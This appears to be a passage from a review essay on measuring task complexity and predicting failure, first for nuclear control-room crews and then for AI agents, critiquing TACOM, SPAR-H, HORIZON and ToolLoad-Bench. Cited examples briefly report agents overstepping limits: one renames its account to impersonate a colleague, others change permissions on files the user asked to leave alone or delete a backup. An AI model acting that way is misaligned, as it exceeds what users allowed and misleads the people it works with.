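It gives a 6% chance of error at a score of 3.6, 47% at 5 and 85% at 6. It also predicts about 16 errors in the 49 attempts at tasks scoring above 4.5, but the crews made none. One task accounts for 37 of those attempts, and it may have been easy for its score.

The steep upper part of the curve depends on long tasks that Jang and Park constructed. To get data at high scores, they joined ten consecutive tasks at a time and added up the errors. The resulting 23 long tasks had scores between about 5.8 and 6.6, and an error in nearly every attempt. In one long task, crews made 8 errors on two early tasks, which they attempted 23 and 20 times. Only 9 attempts reached the end, so the analysis records 8 errors in 9 attempts.

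Joining tasks also makes a rising error curve almost inevitable. If each of ten tasks independently has a 7% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 52%, even if the complexity of the individual tasks has no effect.

How well a complexity score predicts errors also depends on the type of error. Park, Kim and Jang (2022), in *Empirical estimation of human error probabilities*, studied 18 simulated accidents in an older control room with switches and dials. They separated wrong actions from omissions, where an operator fails to do something required. The TACOM score reduced the deviance, a statistic that is higher when a model fits badly, by about 8% for wrong actions (from 387.7 to 358.3) and by less than 1% for omissions (from 649.8 to 645.3). Even the 8% figure is hard to interpret, because the analysis left out every step that operators had completed without error and added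 53 combined tasks.

Park and colleagues suspect that omissions depend more on how fast the plant is changing than on how complicated the procedure is. Some omissions occurred on a step that required operators to watch for a trigger condition while doing other work and to act whenever it occurred. On another step, two of the three omissions involved an instruction in a caution note, which TACOM doesn't score. TACOM has no equivalent of Wood's dynamic complexity, so it isn't surprising that it doesn't predict omissions like those on the first step.

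### Operators and students

A complexity score would be more useful if it worked for performers with different training. *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compared professional operators with students on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator. For errors of all kinds, the curves relating the score to the chance of an error were almost identical for the two groups. As the score rose from 4 to 5, the chance of an error rose from about 20% to 60% on Rancor, and from about 20% to 50% among operators on the full simulator. For omissions alone, the curves differed considerably depending on who did the task.

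The setting may partly explain the similarity between students and operators. Rancor's designers wanted newcomers to learn it quickly, and both groups had written procedures to follow. An operator's experience probably matters more when there is no procedure or the procedure doesn't fit the situation.

Liu and Li (2014), in *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR‐H*, found a stronger role for experience. In their simulated control task, error rates fell as people gained experience, and the effect of task complexity on errors depended on experience and available time. A fixed relationship between complexity and error would therefore have been wrong for some participants.

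### Multiplying a base error rate

Safety engineers often assume such a fixed relationship. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors, so that engineers can include those errors in a plant's risk assessment. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from a base error rate of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. An analyst then multiplies this rate by a number for each of eight factors, including complexity, training, stress and the time available.

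| Factor | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 | not used |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate | 2 | 2 |
| | High | 5 | 5 |
| Training and experience | Low | 10 | 3 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a crew has to work out which fault set off a burst of alarms, and the analyst rates this diagnosis as highly complex. If everything else is normal, the estimated chance of error is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. It rises to 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5 for a poorly trained crew and falls to 0.01 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.025 for a highly experienced one. The estimates for these two crews differ by a factor of 20, while moving from nominal to high complexity changes the estimate by a factor of 5.

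The evidence for these multipliers is thin. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the complexity values to a table in a 1983 handbook on human error. The table gives error rates for operators who respond to several alarms at once: 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. SPAR-H's developers treated three alarms as nominal complexity, four as moderate and six as high, which gives multipliers of 1, 2 and 5. They applied these multipliers to all complex tasks, including diagnoses, though the table is about actions.

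The training multipliers depend even more on judgement. The handbook entries that Boring and Blackman list beside low training give a factor of 2, but SPAR-H uses 10 for a diagnosis and 3 for an action. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the factors may overlap and may not multiply as the method assumes. Liu and Li's experiment supports this doubt, and they measured higher error rates than SPAR-H predicted.

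Jang and Park propose replacing the analyst's judgement of complexity with a TACOM score. Scores up to 3.6 would count as nominal, scores from 3.6 to 5.1 as moderate, and anything above as high. Their data allow a rough check of SPAR-H's complexity multipliers. Crews made 20 errors in 558 attempts at nominal tasks and 51 in 413 attempts at moderate ones, so the error rate was about 3.4 times as high for moderate tasks, compared with SPAR-H's multiplier of 2. The data can't test the multiplier of 5 for high complexity, because they include only two attempts at individual tasks with scores above 5.1.

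### Teams and individuals

Crews run control rooms, but SPAR-H applies its multipliers to an individual. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that methods like SPAR-H miss accidents in which a team settles on the wrong explanation or junior members don't voice their doubts. To find out whether complexity affects teams and individuals differently, researchers need to vary complexity while keeping the rest of the task the same.

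Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (*Task complexity moderates group synergy*, 2021) did this in a two-phase experiment. Like Wood, they defined complexity by the number of components in a task and the dependencies between them. They chose a type of task with known computational complexity, so they could vary it without relying on anyone's opinion of what was hard. Watts, one of the researchers, describes the experiment as preregistered, meaning the team recorded its plan in advance.

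Almaatouq and colleagues found that the balance between the benefits and drawbacks of working together depended on task complexity. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the study, teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. MIT Sloan reports that Almaatouq advises managers who want a workable solution quickly to give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working independently. The advice also depends on how the manager measures performance.

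Complexity changed which performers did better. The one-parameter IRT model can't represent this, so an evaluator predicting difficulty would need a separate term for how each kind of performer responds to complexity.

The experiment gives better causal evidence than the control room records, where high-scoring tasks differ from low-scoring ones in many other ways. But it covers one kind of task, and the same pattern might not hold for writing a report or negotiating a contract. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, rates many tasks on many dimensions. Ratings like these let a researcher fit a predictor on some tasks and test it on others, whereas the TACOM studies of completion times and errors tested their curves on the same data used to fit them.

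### Using the human record for AI agents

TACOM needs a written procedure to score, and Jang and Park say that applying it to tasks without one requires more discussion. Most agent benchmarks give a goal and leave the agent to find the steps, so an evaluator would have to score a reference solution, which agents may not follow.

Agents also differ from the crews in the digital control room, who had trained for exactly this kind of work and made errors in only about 7% of attempts. A sub-measure that matters little for those crews could matter a lot for an agent. Plant knowledge, for example, has a small weight in TACOM, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may fail even a short task. It would make sense to keep the sub-measures separate, fit new weights to agents' results, and test the predictions on tasks left out of the fit. The score should also have to predict agents' results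 better than a plain count of actions does.

That comparison is especially important if a benchmark creates hard tasks by chaining easy ones together, since longer chains would fail more often even if only length mattered. A useful score must predict which of two equally long chains fails more often.

The omissions suggest also measuring how many conditions the performer must monitor while doing something else. The flight task has one such condition if the agent must notice a fare rise while it looks up the meeting. TACOM would give the task the same score whether or not the fare could change.

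## Counting steps: a survey of 43 agent benchmarks and the HORIZON experiment

When a task has no written procedure, one option is to count the steps in agents' own runs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, a survey of 43 agent benchmarks by Wang and colleagues, does this to put tasks on a single scale of complexity. The survey mainly examines how closely the benchmarks match real jobs.

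They cite Wood and define task complexity as the number and organisation of the distinct skills and steps a task requires. In practice they count only steps, which they acknowledge mostly corresponds to component complexity. This count captures less than Wood's measure because it ignores information cues. In the Madrid example, choosing a flight needs five cues and finding the meeting needs one, but each would count as one step.

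### From clicks to steps

An agent's log lists low-level actions, such as clicks at screen coordinates. To turn these into steps, Wang and colleagues reuse a method from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). Software compares consecutive screenshots and cuts the log wherever the picture changes sharply, for instance when the agent switches from a browser to a code editor. This produces too many cuts, because zooming in on a page also changes most of the picture. A language model then merges neighbouring segments that serve the same goal. For example, it combines adjusting column widths, bolding a header row and adding borders into one step, formatting the sheet. Finally, the model groups steps into larger ones and writes a goal for each, until a single goal covers the whole run.

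The result is a tree in which every node counts as a task, so one long run supplies many tasks of different sizes. A node's complexity is the number of smallest steps beneath it. Opening a menu on a dictionary website is at level 1, writing functions to load and prepare three datasets is at level 4, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is at level 14.

Wang and colleagues then define an agent's autonomy as the highest level at which it still succeeds often enough:

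autonomy = the largest k for which the success rate at level k is at least H

H is a threshold that the user chooses. Suppose an agent's success rates at levels 1 to 6 are 95%, 88%, 82%, 74%, 81% and 60%. If H is 80%, the agent's autonomy is 5, even though it misses the threshold at level 4. If H is 85%, its autonomy is 2. The definition also requires statistical confidence, which matters when a level contains only a few tasks.

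In software engineering, success rates dropped sharply as the number of steps rose. Most other domains had few tasks above level 6, so there is little evidence about longer work in them. Agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks, which suggests a short task can be hard for reasons a step count misses. Wang and colleagues plot these success rates but don't test whether step counts predict failure better than the benchmarks' own labels. The workflow method also supplies the success labels for the steps, so a mistake in reading a log could affect both the complexity score and the recorded outcome.

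### The 82.6% check

To check the scale, Wang and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of two tasks at adjacent levels and asked whether the higher-level one was more complex. The model agreed with the step count in 82.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. (They mention sampling ten pairs, presumably for each level or benchmark, since 82.6% isn't a possible result from ten.)

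This is weak evidence that the scale measures complexity. Wang and colleagues call a task "more complex" if a person planning it would expect it to take more steps, so the check compares a step count with a guess at a step count and doesn't measure failure. A language model also wrote the descriptions by summarising the steps beneath each node, so a summary of eight steps may mention more things than a summary of seven.

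The evidence that the steps are coherent is better. Wang, Shao and colleagues used a language model to review the steps from their own agents' runs. It classified 95.6% of the steps as matching their stated goals and 98.1% as distinct from neighbouring steps, and its classifications agreed substantially with people's. However, a coherent step may still be unnecessary for the task.

### Leaving out dependencies and change

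Wang and colleagues leave out coordinative and dynamic complexity because both are hard to estimate reliably from benchmark task descriptions. A request to rebook a flight, for example, doesn't mention that the fare might rise. But their step counts come from logs, which also contain evidence about dependencies and change. A log can show that an agent read an order number on one page and typed it into another, which means the later step depended on the earlier one. It can also show that a price changed between two visits to a page.

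Logs would give incomplete information, since an agent can overlook a dependency or never check whether a price has changed. This is a reason to treat such estimates with caution, but it applies to the step counts too.

The survey also counts the distinct skills each task requires, which a language model listed from the task's instructions, without using logs. One skill was enough for 27.0% of tasks, and 32.6% needed four or more. Because agents' behaviour doesn't affect this count, comparing it with success rates would have been a cleaner test, but Wang and colleagues use it only to describe the benchmarks.

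### Required length and observed length

Wang and colleagues cite Hackman in rejecting human completion time as a measure, because it mixes the demands of the task with the ability of the person. The same objection applies to their step counts, which come from what agents did. Merging removes repeated clicks but not detours. One of their level 8 examples is an attempt to find instructions for fine-tuning a model in a README file. A person might only need to open the file and search it, so some of the eight steps may reflect the agent's approach.

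This problem could produce a falling success curve even if complexity had no effect. Suppose every task requires five steps and an agent succeeds at half the tasks. It takes five steps when it succeeds, but when its first approach fails, it tries others and gives up after ten steps. The success rate is then 100% at level 5 and 0% at level 10, though all the tasks are equally complex.

Real runs show a similar pattern. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests a DeepSeek model in a scaffold on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark. The agent succeeded in 88.7% of the runs that ended within 20 actions but only 6.9% of those that took 61 to 100. However, according to the paper, the length of a run reflects both the task's difficulty and the agent's behaviour.

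*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of a particular run, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Merging the waiting turns might reduce them to one step, but renaming the account would still count towards the complexity of asking a question.

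The gap between required and observed length also varies too much for a simple correction. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants that guide a simulated person through everyday jobs. For the jobs each assistant completed, it compares the number of actions the person took with the number needed under ideal guidance. With Claude Fable 5.1, the person took 6.75 times as many actions as needed when the assistant was helping a blind user, but only 1.20 times as many when it was warning someone before a mistake. With Kimi K3, the person took the ideal number of actions when the assistant was helping to find lost objects, but 3.66 times as many when it was giving step-by-step guidance.

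Observed length can also be too short, because a log with a missing tool call would make the task look simpler than it is. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, found that all six of their models failed most often by leaving out a required call, which accounted for about 36% to 57% of each model's failures.

Counting the steps in a reference solution is therefore safer. *InteractiveWorld* measures length this way, and current models' success rates still fall quickly as the number of required actions rises. So the link between length and failure isn't only a result of agents taking unnecessary steps.

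### How HORIZON lengthens tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, make tasks longer on purpose. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the minimum number of effective actions an ideal agent would need, however long a particular agent takes. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, counts as eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out.

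HORIZON's other measure is compositional depth, the number of nested subgoals or conditional branches. A plain sequence has a depth of 1. A task that requires the agent to check a condition, follow one of two plans and then merge the results has a depth of 3.

The HORIZON team lengthen tasks in two ways:

- Extension by depth inserts necessary steps between existing ones. In operating system tasks, each extension typically adds one or two permission checks. In database tasks, it may add two or three filtering operations.
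- Extension by breadth joins separate tasks. One web task asks what customers say about a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost. The minimum length is the sum of the parts, plus any actions needed to switch between them and check earlier work.

The benchmark covers websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. The HORIZON team collected 3,132 runs using GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

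| Domain | Runs | Overall success | Where success collapsed | Planning errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | after very little extension | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | after more extension | 36.7% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | after more extension | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | after very little extension | 94.9% |

In all four domains, success rates fell as the tasks got longer, with a sharp drop at some point. The overall rates aren't a fair comparison of the domains, because they depend on how many runs were at each length.

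For the robot arms, the team also report the success rate at each level:

| Model | Shortest | Second level | Third level | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

These figures are consistent with nine tasks per level, each run three times, so each rate probably comes from 27 attempts. The robot test also lacks the loop of acting and reading results that defines an agent. The model writes a complete plan in advance, software carries it out, and a person judges the result, so the model can't detect that a cube has slipped and pick it up again. The steep fall may therefore reflect the difficulty of writing long plans more than the limits of agents.

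The selection of tasks could exaggerate the fall on websites and operating systems. The HORIZON team started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run. This is a sensible way to exclude broken tasks, but unless the baseline included many attempts, the model will have solved some tasks by luck. It would fail some of those on a second try even at their original length.

### Seven types of failure

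HORIZON sorts failures into seven types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the agent misses a change or an error | a command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | the agent changes permissions on files that the user asked it to leave alone |
| False assumption | the agent treats a guess as a fact | it assumes that every database table records a creation date |
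| Planning error | the agent picks the wrong steps or order | it deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | the agent stops following a constraint that is still in its context | after filtering for new products, it puts a refurbished one in the basket |
| History error accumulation | later steps build on an early mistake | a table that wrongly includes deleted records inflates every later total |
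| Memory limitation | earlier information drops out of the context | the agent loses figures it read earlier while scrolling through a list |

The HORIZON team consider the last three largely specific to long tasks. They used a language model to label the failed runs and compared its labels with a person's on 40 of them. Agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61.

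The team conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This would be useful to know, because it would mean that agents fail at longer tasks for different reasons and not just more often. But the team break the failures down by domain and by model, not by task length, so their breakdowns can't show whether the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer.

The failure counts show large differences between models. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Memory limitations made up 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's, which more often involved the environment (32.5%) or the instructions (16.5%). One caption, however, attributes the same counts to two older models. A length score that predicts GPT-5-mini's failures because of its memory problems might predict Claude's less well.

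The figures also fit poorly with the team's claim that catastrophic forgetting is a main bottleneck. Forgetting and false assumptions together made up only about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures. History error accumulation appeared only in operating system tasks, where it made up 0.1% of failures. The labelling might hide some cases, because the shares add up to about 100% and each run therefore seems to have received only one label. A forgotten constraint that led to a bad plan could have counted as a planning error.

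### Length and depth rise together

HORIZON can't show whether length or depth causes the failures, because it lengthens tasks only by raising depth. For example, the headphones task has eight actions and a depth of 1, and joining it to two similar tasks gives at least 24 actions and a depth of 3. If success falls by 30 percentage points, the drop could come from length, depth or both. More data from tasks built this way wouldn't separate the two effects.

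| Task | Minimum actions | Depth | Does HORIZON's method produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase | 8 | 1 | yes |
| Three joined purchases | 24 or more | 3 | yes |
| One long sequence | 24 | 1 | no |
| One short task with conditional branches | 8 | 3 | no |

The last two tasks would distinguish between length and depth as the cause of the difficulty. Length would be more likely if the long sequence was as hard as the three purchases, and depth would be more likely if the short branching task was as hard as the purchases.

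The meaning of depth also shifts within the paper. By definition, a plain sequence has a depth of 1 however long it is, but inserting another permission check into a sequence raises the depth by one, and so does adding an unrelated task. In the success curves, depth is the number of subtasks, which is closer to component complexity than to coordinative complexity.

Wood's coordinative score wouldn't fully solve this problem. Three separate chains of eight actions have 21 direct dependencies in total, while one chain of 24 has 23. The scores are almost the same, but an early mistake can spoil at most seven later actions in a short chain and 23 in the long one. The length of the longest chain captures this difference.

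Other experiments rule out long context as the main reason that agents fail at long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested tasks of 2 to 32 steps with the context left alone, compressed or padded. At the rates it reports, doubling the number of steps would reduce an 80% success rate to about 72% with the context left alone, 67% with it compressed and 73% with it padded. If long context were the main problem, compressing it should have helped. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a software benchmark, average scores fell from 83.4% at the lowest of eight depth levels to 23.1% at the highest. Among runs with similar context lengths, they still fell by 31.5 to 58.4 percentage points.

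Neither result separates the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the dependencies between them. The same is true of *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), where average accuracy across 24 models fell from 39% on chains of one or two tools to 23% on chains of three or four and 13% on longer ones. Besides being longer, its hardest tasks required the agent to choose among servers and combine several steps.

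The HORIZON team suggest that small errors compound across dependent steps. But in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of 20-segment chains, about twice the rate expected if segments failed independently. Lenient grading of earlier segments may explain part of the gap.

### More turns or more tools

GuardianAgentBench, by Naik and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the longest chain. Each of its 580 scenarios has a reference solution that records which tool calls depend on which. Calls that can run at the same time belong to one turn, and a new turn begins when a call needs an earlier result. For example, when a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days, the agent needs three calls in two turns. It looks up the customer and today's date in the first turn, then uses both results to list the orders in the second.

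The experiment compared the effects of giving the agent more turns and giving it more tools to choose from. The scores are for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over three scaffolds. A run counts as correct only if both the tool calls and the final answer are right.

| | Score at one | Score at seven | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns required | 82.3 | 51.2 | 31.1 |
| Tools available | 78.2 | 62.3 | 15.9 |

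The drop was about twice as large for turns, which is some evidence that a long chain is harder for this model than a large choice of tools. However, a scenario can offer seven tools and require only one, so the number of available tools doesn't measure component complexity, and the comparison isn't one between Wood's component and coordinative scores.

Naik and colleagues also compared existing scenarios and didn't vary turns and tools separately. Scenarios with many turns probably tend to offer more tools, so the drop in score with more turns may be partly due to the extra tools, and vice versa. Most scenarios need one to three turns, so the score at seven turns may be based on very few scenarios. Each extra turn also requires at least one more call, so more turns usually mean more work as well as a longer chain.

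Calls in the wrong order made up only about 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, while missing calls made up 46% to 48%. Long chains might therefore cause more failures mainly because they contain more calls to leave out, rather than because the agent loses track of the order. A benchmark with dependency graphs like these could test this by comparing seven calls that an agent can make at once with seven that it must make one after another.

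## Counting dependencies: ToolLoad-Bench

ToolLoad-Bench tests how well agents use tools. It scores every dependency in a task and predicts an agent's accuracy from the sum of those scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases the benchmark on cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some material overwhelms learners.

### Intrinsic and extraneous load

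The theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new items in working memory at once. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and depends on how many elements a person must handle together. Learning the chemical symbols is a lot of work but imposes little intrinsic load, because a person can learn the symbol for sodium without knowing the one for chlorine. Solving a/b = c for a is a much smaller task, but Chen and colleagues count 28 elements that a novice must relate to one another.

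Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. In one geometry example, a student who reads a solution printed beside a diagram has to find each angle on the diagram, and handles about eight elements. If the steps are printed on the diagram itself, the student may have to handle only two.

Intrinsic load overlaps with Wood's coordinative complexity, since both concern how the parts of a task depend on one another. But Wood's score adds up dependencies over the whole task, while intrinsic load concerns what a person has to keep in mind at once. The chain of thirteen lookups has a high coordinative score but a low intrinsic load, because each lookup needs only the previous answer. Choosing the flight to Madrid has a fairly high intrinsic load for a single act, because it means weighing five cues together, and Wood's model counts those cues under component complexity.

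Language models don't have a working memory like a person's. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also apply the theory to language models, but as an analogy, and they make no claim about how the models work inside. Only experiments can show whether the analogy helps predict failure.

### From a graph to a predicted accuracy

A ToolLoad-Bench task consists of a series of user requests and a set of tools. Wang and colleagues turn the reference solution into a graph whose points are the requests and the required tool calls. An arrow runs to each call from whatever it depends on, either because the call needs data from there or because the order is fixed. Each arrow has a weight:

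weight = δ × (1 + λ × I)

Here δ is the distance, in requests and tool calls, between the point where a piece of information appears and the call that uses it. I is the number of wrong items of the same type that the agent could pick, such as other users' ID numbers, and is 0 for arrows that only fix the order. λ sets how much each wrong item adds. The sum of the weights is the task's intrinsic load.

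Take a short version of the flight task with six turns:

1. The user asks for flights to Madrid on Friday.
2. The agent searches and gets four flights.
3. The user asks it to book the cheapest and tell Marta the arrival time.
4. The agent books the flight.
5. It looks up Marta's address.
6. It emails Marta.

If a result used on the very next turn has a distance of 1, and λ is 0.5, the weights are:

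| Dependency | δ | I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request → search | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search → booking (flight number) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second request → booking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second request → address lookup | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Booking → email (arrival time) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Address lookup → email | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intrinsic load | | | 15 |

Two of the six arrows account for 10 of the 15 points, because the agent has to choose the right one of four flight numbers and the right one of four arrival times. Wood's method would give these four calls a coordinative score of 3, one point for each dependency between calls.

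As with Wood's scores, the total load depends on choices that could reasonably be made differently. It is 9 if λ is 0 and 21 if λ is 1. It is 16 if the agent looks up Marta's address before booking the flight, which is an equally good solution.

For extraneous load, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives each request two scores between 0 and 1, one for ambiguity and one for how easily irrelevant tools could distract the agent. Wang and colleagues add these up over all the requests and combine the two kinds of load:

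total load = intrinsic load + ω × extraneous load

predicted accuracy = e^(−(k × total load + b))

The parameter k is the agent's sensitivity to load, and b sets its accuracy when there is no load. Both differ between models.

The value of ω also differs between models. Wang and colleagues calculate it by dividing the drop in a model's accuracy as extraneous load rises by the drop as intrinsic load rises. The same task therefore has a different total load for each model, and part of the predictor comes from the results it is supposed to predict. This is a mild form of Hackman's circularity. Calculating ω from one set of tasks and testing the formula on another would avoid it.

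The extraneous scores have weaknesses too. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the models tested, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more objective measure would be better.

### Accuracy by load

The benchmark has 500 tasks, which together use 106 tools. Each task needs 4.9 tool calls on average. Wang and colleagues started from 200 tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use. They then generated new graphs and wrote tasks to match, added dependencies to existing graphs, and annotated tasks for two new categories of tools.

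The nine models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. xLAM2-32B, a fairly small model specially trained to use tools over several turns, did best, solving 78.8% of the tasks. GPT-4o solved 68.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B came last with 17.0%.

When Wang and colleagues split the tasks into thirds by intrinsic load, accuracy fell from each third to the next. Llama 3.3 solved only 23% of tasks in the lowest third, and xLAM2 was the only model that stayed above 60% in the highest. Splitting by extraneous load gave a similar pattern. But the extraneous score is a sum over requests, so a longer conversation tends to raise it even when the requests are clear. Some of the drop in this second split may therefore come from longer tasks.

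Wang and colleagues checked the formula with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups tasks by their predicted chance of success and compares the predicted number of successes in each group with the actual number. A low p-value means the gaps are too large to attribute to chance. The formula passed for all nine models, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.89.

A high p-value is weak evidence of a good fit, because the test is not very good at finding mismatches. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide to checking medical risk predictions, advise against using the test at all because it has low statistical power, relies on artificial groups, and gives a p-value that doesn't show the size or kind of any error. They recommend plotting predicted against observed rates, with at least 200 successes and 200 failures for a precise curve. Wang and colleagues plot such curves for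 some models, but on 500 tasks six of the nine models fall short of that minimum, including xLAM2, which failed only 106 tasks.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't show that load separates hard tasks from easy ones. Predicting a 68% chance of success on every task would match GPT-4o's overall success rate but have an AUC of 0.5. Wang and colleagues report no AUC and don't describe testing the curves on tasks left out of the fit.

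### The fitted parameters

Wang and colleagues report values of b that can't be right for their formula. At zero load the formula reduces to e^(−b), and any load lowers it further. For xLAM2, b is 1.22, so the formula can't predict more than about 30%.

| Model | Measured accuracy | k | b | Highest accuracy the formula allows | Highest accuracy with a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM2-32B | 78.8% | 0.034 | 1.22 | 30% | 77% |
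| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 0.067 | 1.71 | 18% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 0.073 | 1.57 | 21% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 0.088 | 1.22 | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.2% | 0.075 | 1.60 | 20% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 0.085 | 1.12 | 33% | 75% |

All six models succeeded more often than the formula allows. It predicts at most 148 successes for xLAM2, which had 394. A Hosmer–Lemeshow test would have rejected predictions that far off, so the nine passes must come from other values or another formula. The b values also put the models in the wrong order. According to Wang and colleagues, a lower b means a stronger baseline, which would make Qwen3-8B the best of the six on the easiest tasks and GPT-4o the worst.

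Perhaps they actually fitted a logistic curve, like the one in item response theory:

predicted accuracy = σ(b − k × total load)

A higher b would then mean a stronger baseline. The numbers make sense for five of the six models. Their curves match the measured accuracy at an average load between 9 and 19, which is plausible given that the flight example scored 15 before any extraneous load. The numbers don't fit xLAM2, whose measured accuracy of 78.8% is still slightly above its curve's maximum of 77.2%. xLAM2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same b, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. These values come from the preprint; Wang and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026.

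There is also a slip in the derivation. Wang and colleagues begin with single calls, each of which succeeds with probability e^(−(k × load + b)), and multiply these together to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. For n calls, the product is

e^(−(k × total load + n × b))

but their final formula contains b only once. If b is 0.1 and there is no load, five calls should succeed 61% of the time, while the final formula gives 90%. The missing factor of n is the effect of the number of calls. On Wang and colleagues' own assumptions, a task with more calls is harder even when the total load is the same, and the final formula leaves this out.

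### More dependencies or more calls?

Wang and colleagues don't compare load with the number of calls. The two must rise together to some extent, since every new call adds at least one arrow. The tasks they made by adding dependencies to an existing graph could help separate load from the number of calls, if the calls stayed the same.

An earlier experiment did hold the number of calls fixed. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, gave agents a set of functions with meaningless names, a few known values and a target value to find. The agents had to work out from the input and output types which function's output to use as input to another. If a function received a wrong input, it returned a wrong number and no error message.

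On tasks with ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time when nine of them fed directly into the tenth, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had four to eight links. So the arrangement of the dependencies matters a great deal, at least for this kind of puzzle. GPT-5 and two other models did slightly better at eight and nine links than at five to seven. Maekawa and colleagues suggest this is because a nearly straight chain leaves fewer branches to choose between.

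This is good evidence that dependencies matter, but it counts against both ways of scoring them. Nine functions feeding a tenth and ten functions in a single chain both have nine dependencies, so Wood's coordinative score is the same for both. ToolLoad-Bench's weights rank them in the wrong order, with the chain lower. If the agent makes one call at a time, the distances between dependent calls add up to 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 when nine functions feed the tenth, but 9 in the chain, where the agent uses each result immediately. The length of the longest chain is a better measure than either score.

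Distance seems to matter for some agents, though. In another test, Maekawa and colleagues made every function return all the values found so far along with its own. This gave the agent no new information, but it no longer had to look back for a value. GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse.

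The results also give some support for counting only wrong items of the same type. Extra functions whose types matched the required ones lowered most models' success rates more than unrelated functions did, and GPT-5 did better with unrelated functions present than with none. Each setting had only five graphs, so the smaller differences could be noise. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model, and a newer one might handle much longer chains.

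### Parts that make each other harder

Multiplying the chances of success for single calls is valid only if each call's chance depends on its own arrows and nothing else, which Wang and colleagues state as an assumption. If it holds, the same increase in load always reduces an agent's accuracy by the same proportion. With k at 0.07, ten more points of load halve accuracy, from 90% to 45% on an easy task and from 20% to 10% on a hard one.

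Under this assumption, the parts of a task can't make each other harder. But an agent might reliably remember the £250 limit, and reliably check that the transfer in Barcelona is long enough, yet forget one of them when it has to do both. The formula multiplies distance and wrong items together within a single arrow, but it includes no such interaction between arrows or between intrinsic and extraneous load.

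That is strange for a formula based on cognitive load theory, whose main idea is limited capacity. A little extra load should do no harm while working memory has room, but a lot of harm once it is full. Chen and colleagues describe 1994 experiments in which Sweller and Paul Chandler taught people to use computer programs. Poor presentation had large effects on material with many interacting elements and none on simple material. Adding the two loads together can't reproduce this. Wang and colleagues also report "performance cliffs", but an exponential curve has no cliff because it falls fastest at the start and then flattens out.

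Independence can also fail in the other direction, as it seems to have when GPT-5.5 beat the expected rate on the long chains in *APIFlow-Bench*.

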